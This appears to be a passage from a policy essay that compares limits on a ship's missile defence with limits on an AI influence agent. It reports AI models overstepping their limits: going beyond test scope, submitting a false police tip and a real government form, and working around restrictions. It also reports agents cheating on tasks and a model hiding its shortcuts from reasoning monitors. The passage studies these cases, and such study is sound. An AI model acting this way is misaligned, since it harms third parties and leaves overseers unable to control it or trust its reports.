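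General-purpose AI models are harder to predict than an anti-missile gun. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses 43 test runs in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of them, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who did five runs would have about a 31% chance of missing the problem. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards, so a military agent might behave much better. Even so, a few clean runs would be weak evidence for approving such an agent in advance.

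Newer models may be more consistent. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat instead of doing a task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, and two of Anthropic's latest models at 4.1%. Several other companies' models had rates above 10%. An agent with 500 opportunities to cheat each day would do so four times at the lowest rate and about 20 times at 4.1%. A commander could accept that much cheating from an agent that sorts documents, but perhaps not from one that talks to frightened people.

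### What does each limit need in order to work?

For autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2022) called for limits on types of target, duration, area, scale and situations of use, along with human supervision and timely deactivation. The table compares these and other limits for a ship's missile defence and an influence agent on an open social network.

| Limit | What it needs | Ship's missile defence | Influence agent |
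|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | A reliable way to recognise them | Strong, because few things resemble an incoming missile | Weak, because profiles can be false |
| Area | Effects that stay in the area | Fairly strong at sea | Weak, because anyone can repost |
| Time | Effects that end when the system stops | Strong | Partial, because old posts stay up |
| Volume cap | A number that keeps total harm acceptable | Partly built in, because ammunition runs out | Easy to enforce, but reduces scale |
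| Approval of irreversible acts | Time to ask, and a way to spot these acts | Impractical for each shot | Practical for a small share of messages |
| Stop conditions | A measurable sign that comes before the harm | Fairly strong | Partial, because harm may show up late |
| Logs | Someone who reads them soon enough | Useful after an incident | Useful for finding and correcting mistakes |
| Automated monitor | Evidence that doesn't depend on the system it checks | Can compare separate sensors | Can check drafts, but may misjudge them |

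*Permitted targets* are the most important limit for the ship. The Red Cross suggests restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, and a missile in flight clearly qualifies. Mistakes are still possible, as when the Patriot system misidentified a British jet as a missile, so a crew near an air corridor needs tighter limits than one in mid-ocean. An influence agent's targets are much harder to identify. Staff might permit it to contact "adults on the coast", but it would often have only a profile to check, and a 14-year-old can claim to be 30.

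*Area and time limits* fail on a social network for a similar reason. Staff can restrict where the agent starts conversations, but a screenshot of one can reach the capital within a minute. The agent can stop posting when the campaign ends, but people will keep reading and sharing what it wrote.

*Volume caps* are easier to enforce because software can count messages. If 0.5% of messages are bad, a cap of 200 a day would let through about one bad message a day. But a cap doesn't limit how harmful any one message is, and a daily total would allow the agent to send all 200 to the same person, so the unit would also need a cap for each recipient. A low cap would protect people fairly well, but the unit would lose the scale that made an agent attractive.

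*Approval of irreversible acts* suits the influence agent better than the ship. Every shot is irreversible, and the crew has no time to approve each one, so the operator approves automatic mode instead. An influence agent can usually wait, so the unit could hold any message that discusses medicine, identifies a real person, contacts the police or might provoke violence. If 2% of an agent's 4,000 daily messages fell into these groups, a reviewer who took three minutes over each could check all 80 in four hours. The weak point is the software that selects those messages, because it could miss one like "He lives behind the church", which contains no name but could get someone killed.

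*Stop conditions* need a sign that appears before the harm. A ship's system could hold fire when an incoming object turns away or sends a friendly identification signal. The agent could stop when too many replies come from abroad, or when the news reports a killing nearby. A person should then decide whether to restart it, because if the agent could restart itself, the condition would only pause it.

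### What happened when Anthropic's models ran under limits

In July 2026 Anthropic had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip written as though by someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

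The model's instructions, set in advance, barred it from logging in or sharing personal information but not from submitting forms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Greek outlet reporter.gr adds that they barred it from submitting anything that could have destructive consequences. That rule arguably covered a false murder tip, but the model had to recognise the tip as destructive to apply it. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. A ban on submitting forms would have required far less judgment from the model, and other software could have enforced it.

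Clear instructions don't always work either. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form, but it submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes these cases and others, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic attributes most of them to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Many began with unclear or impossible tasks. In influence work, an order to win over a hostile town within a week using only approved facts may well be impossible too.

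The known cases did little harm, and Anthropic considers them much less serious than the security incidents it reported earlier in the year. The delay in finding the false tip is more worrying. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the model submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28, and the police heard about it nine days after that, on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable". An influence agent sending 4,000 messages a day would send 288,000 in 72 days.

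Evidence can sit in a log for months before anyone finds it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic reports that it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases of Claude getting into outside companies' systems without authorisation. The search missed some transcripts it should have covered, and in August these turned out to include a fourth case, from January.

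Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases as serious as the first four. One person spending a minute on each of the 9.2 million would have needed more than 70 working years. Automated review can cover far more records than people can, but it finds problems only if someone includes the right records and knows what to look for.

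Monitoring can also happen before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An influence unit could handle messages that seem to break a limit the same way.

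Anthropic's newer safeguards blocked every case from the October report when the company tested them. This is a good sign, but engineers already knew what those cases looked like. Anthropic evidently wanted more proof, because it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that the safeguards were reliable. Removing access is probably the most dependable limit, but an influence agent can't work without internet access.

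### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies use software to check that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. These checks can reveal a problem before any harm occurs, but only while the model keeps writing about what it is doing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) examines a small training run, not used for any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

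A monitor that relied on the model's words would have missed about one shortcut in nine at the start and more than one in three at the end. Anyone counting only mentions of shortcuts would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty caused the drop. The run was small, and signs of a shortcut don't prove the model took one, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

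*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, adds that the company avoids "training directly against our monitors" so that the monitors stay useful. Anthropic's October report warns that its models' explanations of their actions are not a reliable guide to their motives, according to a summary in the Russian article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

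A military unit could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of an influence agent's plans in a week, and the contractor retrains the agent to get fewer flags. The next week, the monitor flags ten. The agent may be behaving better, or it may only be writing less about what it does. To find out, staff would have to compare its messages with known facts and the accounts it contacted with the permitted list. They should also keep some of those checks out of its training.

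The problem is simpler for the ship's missile defence because its crew can compare one radar track with another sensor's, and neither track depends on data the gun reports about its own operation.

### Does speed leave no choice?

The speed argument is strong for missile defence. A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres a second arrives in about 67 seconds. If ten arrive together, a crew that had to approve each shot would have less than seven seconds per missile, and one missed decision could sink the ship. Limits on targets, area and time also work well for missile defence, so the crew gives up little by deciding in advance. The argument is weaker where airliners share the sky, as when the crew of the *Vincennes*, who also had very little time, shot one down.

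In targeting, whether limits set in advance can replace review of each action depends on what the target is doing. A launcher that is about to fire may leave only seconds for review. The Lieber Institute article describes flexible human judgment as workable in narrow, short engagements, but questions whether it can survive long campaigns with a high volume of targets. In many of those campaigns, the attacker sets the pace. The school in Minab could not move, so checking it again would have taken only an hour or a day. The time pressure came from the decision to hit so many targets at once.

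A limit set in advance can also be quick to apply and still be a bad limit. The same article cites reports that Israeli rules in Gaza allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking Hamas member. Israel's army says it follows the rules on proportionality. If the reports are right, the limit worked as intended, and its main effect was to approve those deaths before anyone knew who the civilians were.

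The speed argument is weakest for *influence operations*. An opponent may post thousands of messages an hour, but the problem is mostly volume, and a reply sent ten minutes late rarely leads to a death. Some rumours are urgent, such as a false order to evacuate a town through a minefield. The unit could write and approve corrections for these beforehand and let the agent post them at once, much as a ship's crew prepares for automatic mode. The agent would still need to recognise the rumour reliably, and a person would approve any reply that went beyond the prepared text.
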